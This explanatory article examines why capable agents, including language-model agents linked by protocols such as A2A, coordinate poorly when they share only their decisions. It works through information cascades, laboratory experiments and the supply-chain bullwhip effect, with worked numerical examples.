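# Why capable agents fail together when they see only each other's decisions

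## What agents see of one another, and why it matters

Coordination is the problem of getting separate decision-makers, or agents, to act in ways that fit together when each has its own goal and a partial view of the situation. Agents may be people, firms or programs. A growing number are language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses the actions, often in response to what other such programs have just done. A group of agents can do badly even when every member decides sensibly. One common cause is that members see one another's final decisions, such as an order, a vote or a recommendation, but little of what led to them.

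A wholesaler's main customer, a retailer, normally orders 100 units a week. This week it orders 120. A local festival may have emptied the retailer's shelves, in which case next week's order will drop back to 100, or the retailer may have gained customers for good. The wholesaler aims to keep two weeks of orders in its warehouse. If the rise is temporary, it only has to replace the 120 units it ships. If the rise will last, its stock target goes up from 200 units to 240, and it should order 160 from its own supplier: 120 to replace what it ships and 40 to build up its stock. The retailer's order looks the same in both cases, so the wholesaler has to guess, and its supplier will see only the order it places as a result.

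### Four things an agent can send

The retailer could tell the wholesaler much more than "120 units". The messages it could send can be roughly ranked in four levels by how much they reveal, and the lowest is the decision alone.

The level above the decision is evidence, which the retailer has observed and the wholesaler has not. It might be the date of the festival, or till receipts showing that customers bought 118 units this week after months of about 100. Evidence that one agent has and the others cannot observe directly is called a private signal. If the wholesaler sees the receipts, it can do its own analysis and may well reach a different view from the retailer's.

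The next step up is for the retailer to share its reasons, which explain how it got from its evidence to its order. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at MIT and Cisco, gives the example of a large order that comes with the explanation "inventory low due to a local demand spike". It argues that agents further up the chain still cannot tell a temporary fluctuation from a longer-term shift. The example somewhat understates what reasons can convey, since the word "spike" already suggests a temporary rise and the retailer could have added that it expects the rise to pass. But a reason explains only the decision the retailer made, not what it would have done had things been different.

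The top rung of the ladder is a statement of how the decision would change under other conditions, which Chopra and colleagues call a sensitivity. In their example, an agent orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if upstream capacity improved.

A little notation makes the difference between the steps clearer. Write the retailer's order as a function *f* of the conditions *x* it faces: demand, stock, delivery times and so on. The whole function is its response rule, a full description of what it would decide under each condition. Its decision is a single value of that function, *f*(*x*₀), at the conditions *x*₀ that hold this week. A sensitivity describes how the function moves near that point:

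*f*(*x*₀ with 10% more demand) − *f*(*x*₀) = 15 units

Fifteen units on top of 120 is a rise of 12.5%, so the wholesaler learns that this retailer's orders grow about a quarter faster than its sales. The wholesaler can use that ratio to interpret later jumps. If next month's order is up by 25%, the retailer's sales have probably risen by about 20%. This assumes that the retailer described itself correctly, that its rule is close to a straight line over that range, and that demand caused the jump. The wholesaler could not get that ratio from the order alone or from "inventory low".

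The wholesaler cannot tell from the two numbers whether the rise will last, which was its original question. In a fuller version of the example, Chopra and colleagues add "Current spike seems temporary" to the message, which is a judgement about the world that an ordinary explanation could have included just as well. A sensitivity helps with the original question indirectly. If the retailer says "should sales fall back to 100 next week, I will order 90", the wholesaler still does not know whether sales will fall back, but it can plan for either case.

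An agent can share one step without sharing the others. For example, it can send a sensitivity but withhold its sales figures, or share the figures without comment. Higher steps are also harder to check. The wholesaler sees the retailer's order and could in principle audit the receipts. But a reason is the retailer's account of its own thinking, and a sensitivity is a forecast of its own behaviour, which nobody can test until the condition occurs.

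### The claim that sharing only decisions makes groups brittle

In an October 2025 paper, Chopra and colleagues argue that coordination becomes "brittle" when agents share only their final decisions, because no agent can see the others' reasoning or constraints, and the group fails even though each agent's choices are locally rational. The paper proposes a remedy, the Ripple Effect Protocol, in which agents send sensitivities along with their decisions.

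The paper uses "brittle" to describe groups of individually "smart" agents that end up with poor outcomes, but it doesn't formally define the word. A workable reading is that a group is brittle if an ordinary disturbance that any member could handle alone pushes the whole group into a bad result or keeps it from settling down.

"Individually capable" describes an agent's skill. A capable wholesaler would manage its stock well if demand followed a known pattern and its supplier always delivered. A choice is "locally rational" if it is the best one for the agent's own goal, given what the agent can see and what the others are doing. Ordering 160 units is locally rational for a wholesaler with good reason to think the rise will last, even if the rise turns out to be a brief one caused by a festival. Capable agents sometimes make choices that are not locally rational, and an agent following a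 very simple rule sometimes makes the best choice available.

If a supply chain fails because its members cannot do stock arithmetic, more capable members will fix it, and the failure is not evidence for the claim about brittleness. That claim is about failures in which every agent made the best choice available to it. A stronger model changes little in those cases, so the remedy has to be a change in what the agents can see or in the rules they act under. Real groups of language-model agents could easily have both problems at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of a bad result is due to missing information.

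Sharing only decisions may well harm groups of language-model agents, but the experiments by Chopra and colleagues do not show that it does. For the general claim, they cite three works that predate such agents by many years: experiments on coordination games by Cooper and colleagues (1990), an analysis of distorted orders in supply chains by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), and a survey of multi-agent systems by Stone and Veloso (2000). Their own experiments do use language-model agents, but the comparison group exchanged free-form reasons as well as decisions. The experiments therefore compare two ways of sharing more than decisions and never test sharing decisions alone, even though the paper's conclusion describes the comparison as one with "decision-only communication".

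### Why agents are opaque to one another

Firms have never shown their trading partners everything, and the standards that now connect language-model agents do not require full disclosure either, although it would be the obvious remedy.

The Agent2Agent Protocol, or A2A, is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and hand work back and forth. Google announced it in April 2025 and transferred it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026). By November, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026). *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), a post by the project itself, counts more than 150 organisations as backers and lists supply chains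 among the places where A2A already runs in production, which makes the protocol directly relevant to the wholesaler's problem.

Suppose the retailer's agent places its order over A2A. It first fetches the wholesaler's Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists what the wholesaler's agent can do and how to reach it. Then it sends a message with one or more parts, each holding text, a file or structured data. The wholesaler's agent either answers at once or opens a task, which is a job with its own identifier that moves through a fixed set of states such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". The wholesaler's agent returns the task's output, perhaps an order confirmation, as a file or a block of data.

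Neither side sees the other's internal workings at any point in this exchange. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a guiding principle called "Opaque Execution", which means that agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". According to Ghumare, a developer gets a card, a task number and the states that the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

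The reasons for this are mostly commercial. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the introduction to the project's code, cites security and intellectual property, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds data privacy. For example, the retailer's agent may have the prices quoted by rival wholesalers in its memory, and its plan may reveal how badly the retailer needs the stock. There is also a practical reason. Companies build their agents on different models, platforms and tools, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes. A standard that required every agent to expose its inner workings would first need a common format for them, and an agent that simply follows a hand-written ordering rule has no reasoning to share.

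An agent can still explain itself. A message part can hold any text, so the retailer's agent can write "120 units, because of the festival", attach the week's receipts, or list its sensitivities as structured data. The wholesaler's agent can also ask whether the rise will last by putting the task into the "input required" state, which pauses it until the client supplies more information. A2A permits every step of the ladder but requires only enough content to make up a message. Whether the wholesaler learns anything beyond the number depends on what the developers of the two agents thought to include.

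One company's experience suggests that they may not include enough. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data firm, moved three specialist agents of their in-house assistant behind A2A. They report, in Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, that the protocol does not carry enough provenance, meaning information about where an answer came from, for a second person to check the answer. That is a gap at the evidence step, and it turned up among agents that all served one company's own assistant. (The engineers say they would choose A2A again.)

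Eon could at least investigate, because when one organisation runs all the agents, its staff can read the logs, change the prompts or make every agent attach its data. When the agents belong to different organisations, nobody can do this for all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share, from a single owner, through several organisations under agreed rules, to the open internet. They warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The retailer and the wholesaler are in that position, since each can inspect its own agent and find nothing wrong with it.

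Sensitivities are attractive because they describe an agent's behaviour without exposing how it works internally. The retailer can say that it would order 15 more units if demand rose by 10% without revealing the model, memory or supplier quotes behind that figure. But enough such statements, over enough conditions, would reveal the response rule itself, which some firms treat as a trade secret.

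### Three mechanisms that go by one name

Agents that see only one another's decisions can fail together in at least three ways. In an information cascade, agents choose one after another, and at some point each newcomer does best to copy the earlier choices regardless of its private signal, so later agents learn nothing from its choice. In the bullwhip effect, orders swing more widely at each step away from the final customer, because each stage of a supply chain has to base its orders on those of the stage below it and deliveries take time. In simultaneous correction, all the agents respond at once to the others' last decisions. Each makes a change that would have been right if the others had not changed too, and together they overshoot.

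People often use "information cascade" loosely, for any error that spreads from agent to agent. Chopra and colleagues, for example, list the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which four stages of a supply chain order from one another, under "supply chain information cascades". The game doesn't fit the strict sense well, because a retailer's order in a bullwhip still moves with demand and only exaggerates it. A wholesaler that knows the size of the exaggeration, such as the factor of 1.25 above, can divide it out. In a strict cascade, an agent would make the same choice whatever its private signal said, so other agents can't work out the signal from the choice. They need someone to send them the evidence itself.

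When agents correct their decisions at the same time, more evidence may not help at all. Imagine two delivery firms with the same live traffic map. Both see that the north road is jammed and the south road is clear, so both send their vans south and cause a jam there. The next morning, both switch back. Neither firm has a private signal to share, but neither knows what the other is about to do.

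## Information cascades: how copying choices discards evidence

In an information cascade, agents act in turn and each has a private signal, whereas the two delivery firms acted at the same moment and had the same information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave an early model of the process, and Abhijit Banerjee published a closely related one the same year. The agents in both models reason perfectly, want the right answer and gain nothing by misleading anyone, but they can still all make the same mistake, even when the group holds more than enough evidence to avoid it.

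### How a cascade starts

Suppose the shopkeepers on a street decide in turn whether to stock a new drink. Before any trials, the drink is equally likely to sell or flop. Each shopkeeper runs a small private trial that gives the right answer with probability *p* = 0.7, and the trials err independently. A shopkeeper sees whether the earlier ones stocked the drink, but not their trial results or sales. She does well if she stocks a drink that sells or declines one that flops, and her neighbours' choices don't affect her profit.

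Ada chooses first. She has only her own trial, so she follows it, and everyone after her can infer her result from her choice. Ben chooses second. If his trial agrees with Ada's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the drink will sell. Ada and Ben both stock it if both trials come out good, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. They also both stock it if Ada's trial is good, Ben's is bad and the coin toss comes out for stocking, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.105. The total is 0.595, or *p*(*p* + 1)/2. By the same arithmetic, they both decline with probability 0.195, and they disagree with probability 0.21.

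Cleo sees that both have stocked the drink, and gets a bad result from her own trial. She can infer from Ada's choice that Ada's trial was good, which makes the odds 7 to 3 that the drink will sell. Ben's choice is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. Once Ada has stocked the drink, Ben does the same with probability 0.85 if it will sell and 0.65 if it will flop. Multiplying 7/3 by 0.85/0.65 gives odds of about 3.05 to 1, a probability of 75%. Cleo's bad trial lowers the odds to 1.31 to 1, or 57%, so she should still stock the drink. She would also have stocked it after a good trial.

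Cleo stocks the drink whatever her trial found, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing by watching her. He faces the same odds of 3.05 to 1 that she did, so he also stocks the drink whatever his own trial finds. Everyone after him does the same, and this is the cascade. If Ada and Ben had disagreed, their choices would have cancelled out and Cleo would have been in Ada's position. The cascade is put off only while each new pair of shopkeepers also disagrees, and the chance of that continuing through ten shopkeepers is about 0.0004.

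In the long run, then, the share of cascades that are correct is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. The general formula is

*p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

Which cascade the street gets depends heavily on the chance order of the trial results. If two good results come before two bad ones, every shop stocks the drink, but if the two bad ones come first, none of them do.

### What the street loses

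A shopkeeper who ignored her neighbours would be right 70% of the time, so copying helps a little. But the shopkeepers' combined evidence is far better than that. If the first 101 shopkeepers pinned their trial results to a noticeboard, the majority would be wrong only about 13 times in a million. Even the majority of three results would be right 78% of the time, more often than an endless row of copiers.

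| Accuracy of one trial | Correct cascades in the long run | Majority of 101 pooled trials correct |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% |
| 70% | 75% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99.99% |

Groups that see only choices lose the largest share of the possible improvement when individual evidence is weak, which is when they most need to combine it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, shows that the improvement from watching choices is always less than half of what agents would gain from seeing a long series of signals directly. When the signals are very noisy, watching choices brings almost no improvement. This is because a cascade starts as soon as the public evidence outweighs one agent's signal, and it takes little evidence to outweigh a weak signal.

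No one in this example reasons badly. If Cleo had followed her bad trial, Dan and everyone after him would have gained a piece of evidence, but she would have been wrong 57% of the time instead of 43%. Her choice is locally rational, which makes the cascade one of the clearest cases for the claim about brittleness.

It also shows how little extra information Cleo would have to send. Either her trial result or a remark that she would have declined the drink had she gone first would be enough. The remark is a sensitivity, and it reveals her result just as surely as reporting it would.

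### Long cascades are no stronger than short ones

The hundredth shopkeeper sees 99 shops stocking the drink. If the cascade began with Cleo, 97 of those shops were copying, and anyone who understands the situation knows it. The odds are therefore still 3.05 to 1, even though the support looks overwhelming.

Suppose a trade magazine now prints a bad result from one more trial, no more accurate than any shopkeeper's own. The odds fall to 1.31 to 1. A shopkeeper whose own trial was also bad puts them at 0.56 to 1 and declines the drink, while one whose trial was good still stocks it. Choices carry information again, and the street may settle on the opposite answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile for this reason. They contrast them with conformity that rests on punishing dissenters, which a bit of news disturbs much less.

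Because cascades are fragile, published evidence can overturn a wrong one, but a misleading report can also overturn a right one. Evidence released early can do harm even when it is slightly more reliable than anyone's own. Suppose Ada's trial is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If Ben's trial disagrees with hers, he no longer faces a tie and should follow her. Everyone after him should do the same, so the whole street relies on one trial and is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. A public report of that quality, printed before Ada chose, would have the same effect. An expert who goes first helps the street in the long run only if she is right more than 75% of the time, the street's long-run accuracy without her.

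### Choices that reveal more than yes or no

Evidence is lost partly because "stock" and "decline" are such coarse choices. A shopkeeper who is 57% sure the drink will sell makes the same choice as one who is 88% sure. Suppose instead that each can choose what share of a shelf to give the drink. The ideal share is 1 if the drink will sell and 0 if it will flop, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. The best share is then the shopkeeper's probability that the drink will sell. Ada would give it 0.7 of the shelf after a good trial and 0.3 after a bad one. Ben could infer her result from her shelf, combine it with his own, and pass both on through his choice, so nobody's evidence would be lost.

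To reliably reveal an agent's belief, a choice must change whenever the belief does, even slightly. The economist In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that when agents must pick from discrete options, wrong cascades always remain possible. Adding a few options may not help and can even hurt. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider shopkeepers who may choose 0, ½ or 1 and whose trials are right 70% of the time. Ada now does best to pick ½ whatever her trial found, since her average loss is then 0.25, compared with 0.30 if she follows the trial. Her choice therefore reveals nothing, and everyone after her also picks ½. With five options instead of three, the typical long-run error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when trials are right only 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three.

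Cascades can form even when agents choose from a continuous range, as Banerjee's model shows. His agents look for one point on a line, and only an exact hit is rewarded. Some of them have a private tip, which may be either exactly right or pure noise. Copying a predecessor's pick exactly gives an agent some chance of a hit, while moving a little to one side gives almost none, so agents have no reason to adjust their choices slightly to reflect private doubts.

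Order quantities, like the wholesaler's 120 or 160 units, are usually fine-grained enough to keep changing as the evidence changes. We should instead expect cascades in the strict sense in votes, approvals and recommendations to buy or not to buy.

### Strong evidence and slow learning

Cascades also fail to form if private evidence is occasionally very strong. On the street of shopkeepers, no trial result justifies odds beyond 7 to 3, so no trial can reverse the public odds once they pass that mark. Theorists call such signals bounded. Signals are unbounded if the next agent always has some chance of receiving evidence strong enough to outweigh the public odds, however lopsided those odds are. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that agents who see only one another's choices are certain to settle on the right answer eventually if signals are unbounded, but may not if signals are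 bounded.

This may offer little reassurance in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish signals that are very rarely overwhelming from signals that never are. If so, the useful question is how long "eventually" takes.

Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, answered it by tracking the public log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of the odds that an outsider would give after watching every choice so far, and it is a convenient measure because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. When agents see one another's signals, the ratio grows in proportion to *t*, the number of agents who have acted. When they see only choices, it always grows more slowly than that. How much more slowly depends on how often strong signals turn up. For Gaussian signals, which follow the familiar bell curve with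 mean +1 or −1 depending on the truth and standard deviation σ, the ratio approaches

(2√2/σ) × √(log *t*)

The ratio grows very slowly when only choices are visible. If σ is about 1.9, a single signal points the right way 70% of the time. Each visible signal then adds about 0.55 to the ratio on average, so a million of them add about 550,000. By the formula, a million visible choices bring the ratio to only about 5.5, roughly what ten visible signals would add.

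The reason is similar to why learning stopped altogether on the street. Once a consensus exists, an agent who follows it provides only a little evidence that it is right. If the consensus were wrong, the agent might have received a signal strong enough to make it break away, but it conformed. As the consensus strengthens, breaking away requires a more extreme and therefore less likely signal, so each additional agent who conforms adds less evidence than the one before.

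Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also asked how long it takes until agents make their last mistake. With Gaussian signals, a common assumption, the mistakes are certain to stop eventually, but the expected time until they do is infinite because very long waits are too likely for the average to be finite. The expected time is finite when agents can see each other's signals. It can also be finite when they see only choices, if strong signals are common enough.

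### Agents who watch each other again and again

In all these models each agent decides once, whereas trading partners decide every week and gather new evidence in between. Repeated decisions with new evidence prevent a wrong consensus from lasting forever, but they don't restore much of the lost information.

In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) studied a group of *n* agents who each receive a fresh private signal every round, choose, and then see what everyone else chose. An agent working alone makes mistakes with a probability that shrinks roughly like *e*^(−*rt*), where *t* is the number of rounds and the rate *r* depends on the quality of the signals. If the *n* agents shared their signals, the rate would be *n* times as high. If they see only one another's choices and the signals follow a bell curve, the rate is at most four times as high, however large *n*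 is, so even a thousand such agents will eventually make more mistakes than four who share their signals.

The failure starts when a wrong consensus forms by chance in the first few rounds. Each agent then needs unusually strong private evidence to break away, and every round in which nobody does so makes the consensus look slightly more reliable. Agents keep receiving new private signals, so if the group stays wrong for long enough, it becomes almost certain that every member would have chosen correctly using only their own signals. This can't happen in a one-shot cascade, because some of the shopkeepers in a wrong cascade did have misleading trials.

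These results concern the distant future, but Harel and colleagues also studied early rounds. They made individual signals weaker in larger groups, so that pooling the whole group's signals from any one round would give the right answer 84% of the time. In a large enough group, nearly everyone's second, third and fourth choices match the first-round majority, so the group's accuracy stays at or below 84%. Pooling the signals from all rounds would have raised it to 92% by the second round and 98% by the fourth.

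The model assumes that agents care only about the current round, so nobody dissents just to inform others or to see how they react. Harel and colleagues conjecture that more patient agents would face the same limits, but do not prove it.

### What people do in the laboratory

Cascades are hard to identify in ordinary life because an observer who sees people copying one another rarely knows what each of them privately believed. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a study of patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because people ahead of them in the queue had refused them. That fits the model well, but only in a laboratory can researchers hand out the private signals and record them.

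Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced cascades using two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b"s. A die roll determined which urn was used. Six people in turn each drew a ball in private, put it back and announced a guess about which urn it came from. Correct guesses earned money. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. In theory, people should follow an established cascade even when their own ball contradicts it, but more than a quarter of the time they went with the ball.

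Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the same kind of game at Caltech and UCLA with sequences of 20 and 40 people, using signals that were right either five or six times in nine. In theory, nearly every sequence should have settled permanently into one cascade. Only 17 of the 206 shorter sequences and 8 of the 116 longer ones did. In the others, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, about three to eight times per sequence depending on the set-up.

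In 84% of collapses, the person who broke the cascade had a signal that contradicted it, so later players were right to take notice. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct in more than 21% of cases, while correct cascades gave way to wrong ones less than 6% of the time. The groups therefore moved slowly towards the truth. Goeree and colleagues estimate that people treated their own signal as if it were worth about two and a half signals, enough for someone in Cleo's position to ignore two predecessors. Cascades held up much better when signals were stronger. In one additional session with signals that were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences locked in.

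Researchers disagree about how strongly people favour their own evidence. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments and found that the average player went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A player who only wanted to be right would switch at anything better than even odds. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, even though the experimenters had set it and the players knew it. Using the true values and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, they found a switching point of about 1.6 to 1. Players who should have followed others did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite a later experiment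 of their own, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly vanished. Their correction seems sound, so the bias is probably real in most of these experiments but smaller than the 2010 figures suggest.

This bias helps the group. Suppose Ben trusts his own trial slightly too much, so he follows it whenever it disagrees with Ada's choice instead of tossing a coin. He is no less likely to be right, since he was facing a tie. But Cleo can now infer both results exactly, and the street's long-run accuracy rises from 75% to about 81%. If everyone who faced a tie did the same, it would reach 84%. In the experiments by Goeree and colleagues, 85% of the people who faced a tie did follow their own signal. Mild overconfidence therefore partly protects human groups from cascades, and we can't assume that language-model agents share it.

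### Having some agents decide before they look

Besides relying on stubborn members, a group can control what each member sees and when. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some present-day courts, including those of the US Navy, use a similar order. If the most respected judge voted first, the others might have good reason to ignore their own views of the case. If she votes last, her vote can't influence theirs, and she can still use everything she has heard.

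Junior judges can still copy each other, so a stricter rule would require several agents to choose before seeing anyone else's choice. Suppose the first eleven shopkeepers write down their decisions in private and reveal them together. All eleven follow their own trials, so their choices contain eleven independent pieces of evidence. The majority is right 92% of the time, and everyone later in the street can do at least that well by following it. On a street of 101 shops, more than 90 choose correctly on average, compared with about 76 when everyone can see earlier choices from the start.

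The rule disadvantages the early deciders, who are right 70% of the time and might have reached 75% by watching others. The loss is small, but none of them would accept it out of self-interest, so somebody has to impose the rule. That is easy for a court or a company that runs all the agents, but much harder among separate firms. The rule also depends on the early deciders having separate evidence. If all eleven shopkeepers bought the same faulty trial from the same supplier, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than a single result.

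A sealed yes or no records only the direction of each agent's view, even when the agents have independent evidence. In the large groups that Harel and colleagues studied, everyone makes the first choice without seeing the others', but the group still gets stuck on the first majority, because a bare majority of weak opinions contains less information than the signals behind them. When evidence varies in strength, asking the early deciders for a probability would be better, because an agent with a decisive result would then count for more than one who was barely better than guessing.

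## The bullwhip effect: how orders distort demand

An order quantity contains more information than a shopkeeper's yes or no, but the supplier sees only a single number that combines the buyer's sales, stock, delivery times and guesses about the future.

Procter & Gamble named the resulting problem the bullwhip effect. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, the company's logistics executives found that shop sales of Pampers nappies fluctuated only moderately. Distributors' orders fluctuated much more, and Procter & Gamble's orders to suppliers such as 3M fluctuated even more. Hewlett-Packard found the same pattern in its printer business, where the printer division's orders for integrated circuits fluctuated most.

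### The Beer Game

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the Beer Game, which MIT developed to teach management students. Researchers now also run it with language-model agents. Four players each manage one stage of a supply chain, from retailer to wholesaler to distributor to factory. Each week, a player receives a delivery, fills the latest order from the stage below as far as stock allows, and decides how much to order from the stage above. The factory "orders" by starting production, and its capacity is unlimited. Unfilled orders go into a backlog. Each case of beer costs $0.50 a week in stock and $1 a week in backlog. The players try to minimise their team's total cost, so they have no conflict of interest.

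An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks for its own production. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see their own records and the orders from the stage below, and the rules forbid them to talk.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; final version 1989) describes the classic version, which starts in balance, with 12 cases in stock at every stage and 4 cases a week flowing down the chain. In week 5, customer purchases rise to 8 cases a week and stay there.

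Suppose all four players follow the same plausible rule. Each orders as much as the stage below has just ordered, plus a quarter of any shortfall from its usual stock of 12 cases, rounded to the nearest case. In week 5, the retailer receives 4 cases and sells 8, which leaves 8 in stock. It orders 9 cases, 8 to match its sales and 1 towards the shortfall of 4. Until that order arrives in week 9, the retailer's stock falls by 4 cases every week, and its orders climb to 10, 11 and 12.

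The order for 9 cases reaches the wholesaler in week 7. The wholesaler can't tell that 8 of them were sales and 1 was a stock correction, so it treats all 9 as demand. It receives 4 cases and ships 9, which leaves 7 in stock. It then orders 9, plus about 1 towards the 5 it is now short. The next week it has to ship 10, its stock falls to 1, and it orders 13. The distributor and the factory do the same with larger numbers.

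| Stage | Week the rise arrives | First four orders from that week |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 5 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| Retailer | 5 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Wholesaler | 7 | 10, 13, 16, 19 |
| Distributor | 9 | 12, 17, 23, 30 |
| Factory | 11 | 14, 22, 33, 44 |

Over four weeks, the factory starts brewing 113 cases, while customers buy 32. When the beer arrives, every stage has far too much and cuts its orders sharply.

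Some of this is unavoidable. The retailer loses 16 cases of stock before any larger delivery can reach it, so it eventually has to order 16 extra cases if it wants its stock back to 12. A retailer that understood this perfectly, and knew the rise was permanent, would order 24 cases in week 5 and 8 every week after that. The wholesaler would then see orders jump from 4 to 24 and drop back to 8, and could not tell whether the cause was a one-off refill or a brief rush of customers.

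In the earlier festival example, the wholesaler could work out the retailer's sales by dividing out a known exaggeration. That doesn't work here, because orders for 9, 10, 11 and 12 cases all correspond to sales of 8. The wholesaler would also need to know the retailer's stock and ordering rule.

### Four good reasons to exaggerate

The players in this trace use a crude rule, but *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) showed that buyers who make no mistakes can produce the same effect. The paper begins with an ideal case in which past sales don't help predict future sales, the supplier always delivers after the same delay, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. The best policy is then to top up to the same stock level every period, so each order equals the last period's sales and orders vary exactly as much as sales do. Removing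 any one of these four conditions gives buyers a reason to make their orders more variable.

**Demand forecasting** amplifies the swings when high sales tend to last. A buyer who has just sold more than usual should then expect further high sales, so it should replace what it sold and also raise its stock target. Suppose half of any deviation from normal sales carries over into the next period. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the variance of a perfectly rational retailer's orders is 1.75 times the variance of its sales, even if deliveries are immediate. With a delay of four periods, it is about 2.9 times, because the retailer needs stock to cover more periods and a change in the forecast affects all of them.

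**Order batching** happens because placing or transporting an order has a fixed cost, which makes daily ordering wasteful. For example, five shops might each sell an average of 10 units a day, with a variance of 9, and order once every five days. If each shop orders on a different day, the supplier's daily orders have a variance of 45, the same as the shops' combined daily sales. If each shop picks its day at random, the variance is 2,045, and if they all pick the same day, it is 10,045. The last case is common in practice. Lee and colleagues describe manufacturers that receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its final week because their customers all plan by the calendar month.

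**Price changes** encourage buyers to stock up when the price is low and wait when it is high. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer fills its store to 100 units during a promotion and then orders nothing until its stock drops below 30, although its customers buy throughout.

In **shortage gaming**, buyers inflate their orders because they expect the supplier to ration. If a factory has 100 units and divides them in proportion to orders, two retailers who each want and order 80 will get 50 each. If one orders 160 instead, it gets 67, so both have a reason to order more than they want. Lee and colleagues warn that orders may then be worse than useless as a guide to demand, and buyers have the same reason to inflate the forecasts they send in advance.

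The causes need different remedies. Sales data from the shops help with the first. For batching, the paper recommends making orders cheaper to place and scheduling regular deliveries, and for price changes, it recommends one steady low price. Sharing production and stock figures can reassure buyers who wrongly fear a shortage, but in a real shortage they still compete for the same goods. General Motors allocated scarce cars according to dealers' past sales, which removed the reward for inflating orders. Giving other agents more information therefore directly addresses only part of the problem, even when everyone in the chain is rational.

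### What sharing demand can and cannot do

*The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, calculates how much forecasting alone contributes to the effect. In their model, a retailer faces demand that varies randomly around a fixed average, independently in each period. The retailer doesn't know this average, so it estimates it from demand over the last *p* periods. It then sets its stock target at *L* times that estimate, where *L* is the delivery delay plus one period.

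At the end of each period, the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest drops out. The target therefore changes by *L*/*p* times the difference between the two. The retailer orders what it has just sold plus the change in its target:

order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × newest sales − (*L*/*p*) × oldest sales

The two sales figures are independent, so the variance of the order is the variance of sales multiplied by (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)². Multiplied out, this gives

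variance of orders / variance of demand = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

If the retailer also adds safety stock based on an estimate of how much demand varies, the ratio can only be higher, so the formula is a lower bound. The derivation assumes the retailer can return surplus stock for free, because the calculated order is occasionally negative. Chen and colleagues report that this assumption made little difference in simulations.

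With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the ratio is 2.12. If four such stages are in a row and each forecasts from the orders it receives, the bounds multiply, and the factory's orders vary at least 2.12⁴, or about 20, times as much as customer demand. If every stage forecasts from customer demand instead, the delays add up, and the formula with a total *L* of 8 gives a ratio of 9.32.

| Stage | Lower bound, seeing only orders | Exact value, seeing only orders | Exact value, seeing customer demand |
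|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 9.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 37.7 | 9.3 |

The exact values come from applying the ordering equation four times, with no safety stock. They exceed the bound because a high order tends to lead to a low one *p* periods later, and the next stage's forecast amplifies the difference. Sharing demand therefore helps more in this example than one would expect from comparing 20 with 9.

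Sharing demand data still leaves the factory with orders that vary nine times as much as sales. Every stage has the right data and uses the same method, but each one adjusts its stock target whenever the forecast moves, and the stage above has to supply all the adjustments below it. *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, a set of lecture slides by Simchi-Levi, who co-wrote the chapter, also concludes that central demand information can reduce the bullwhip effect but not eliminate it.

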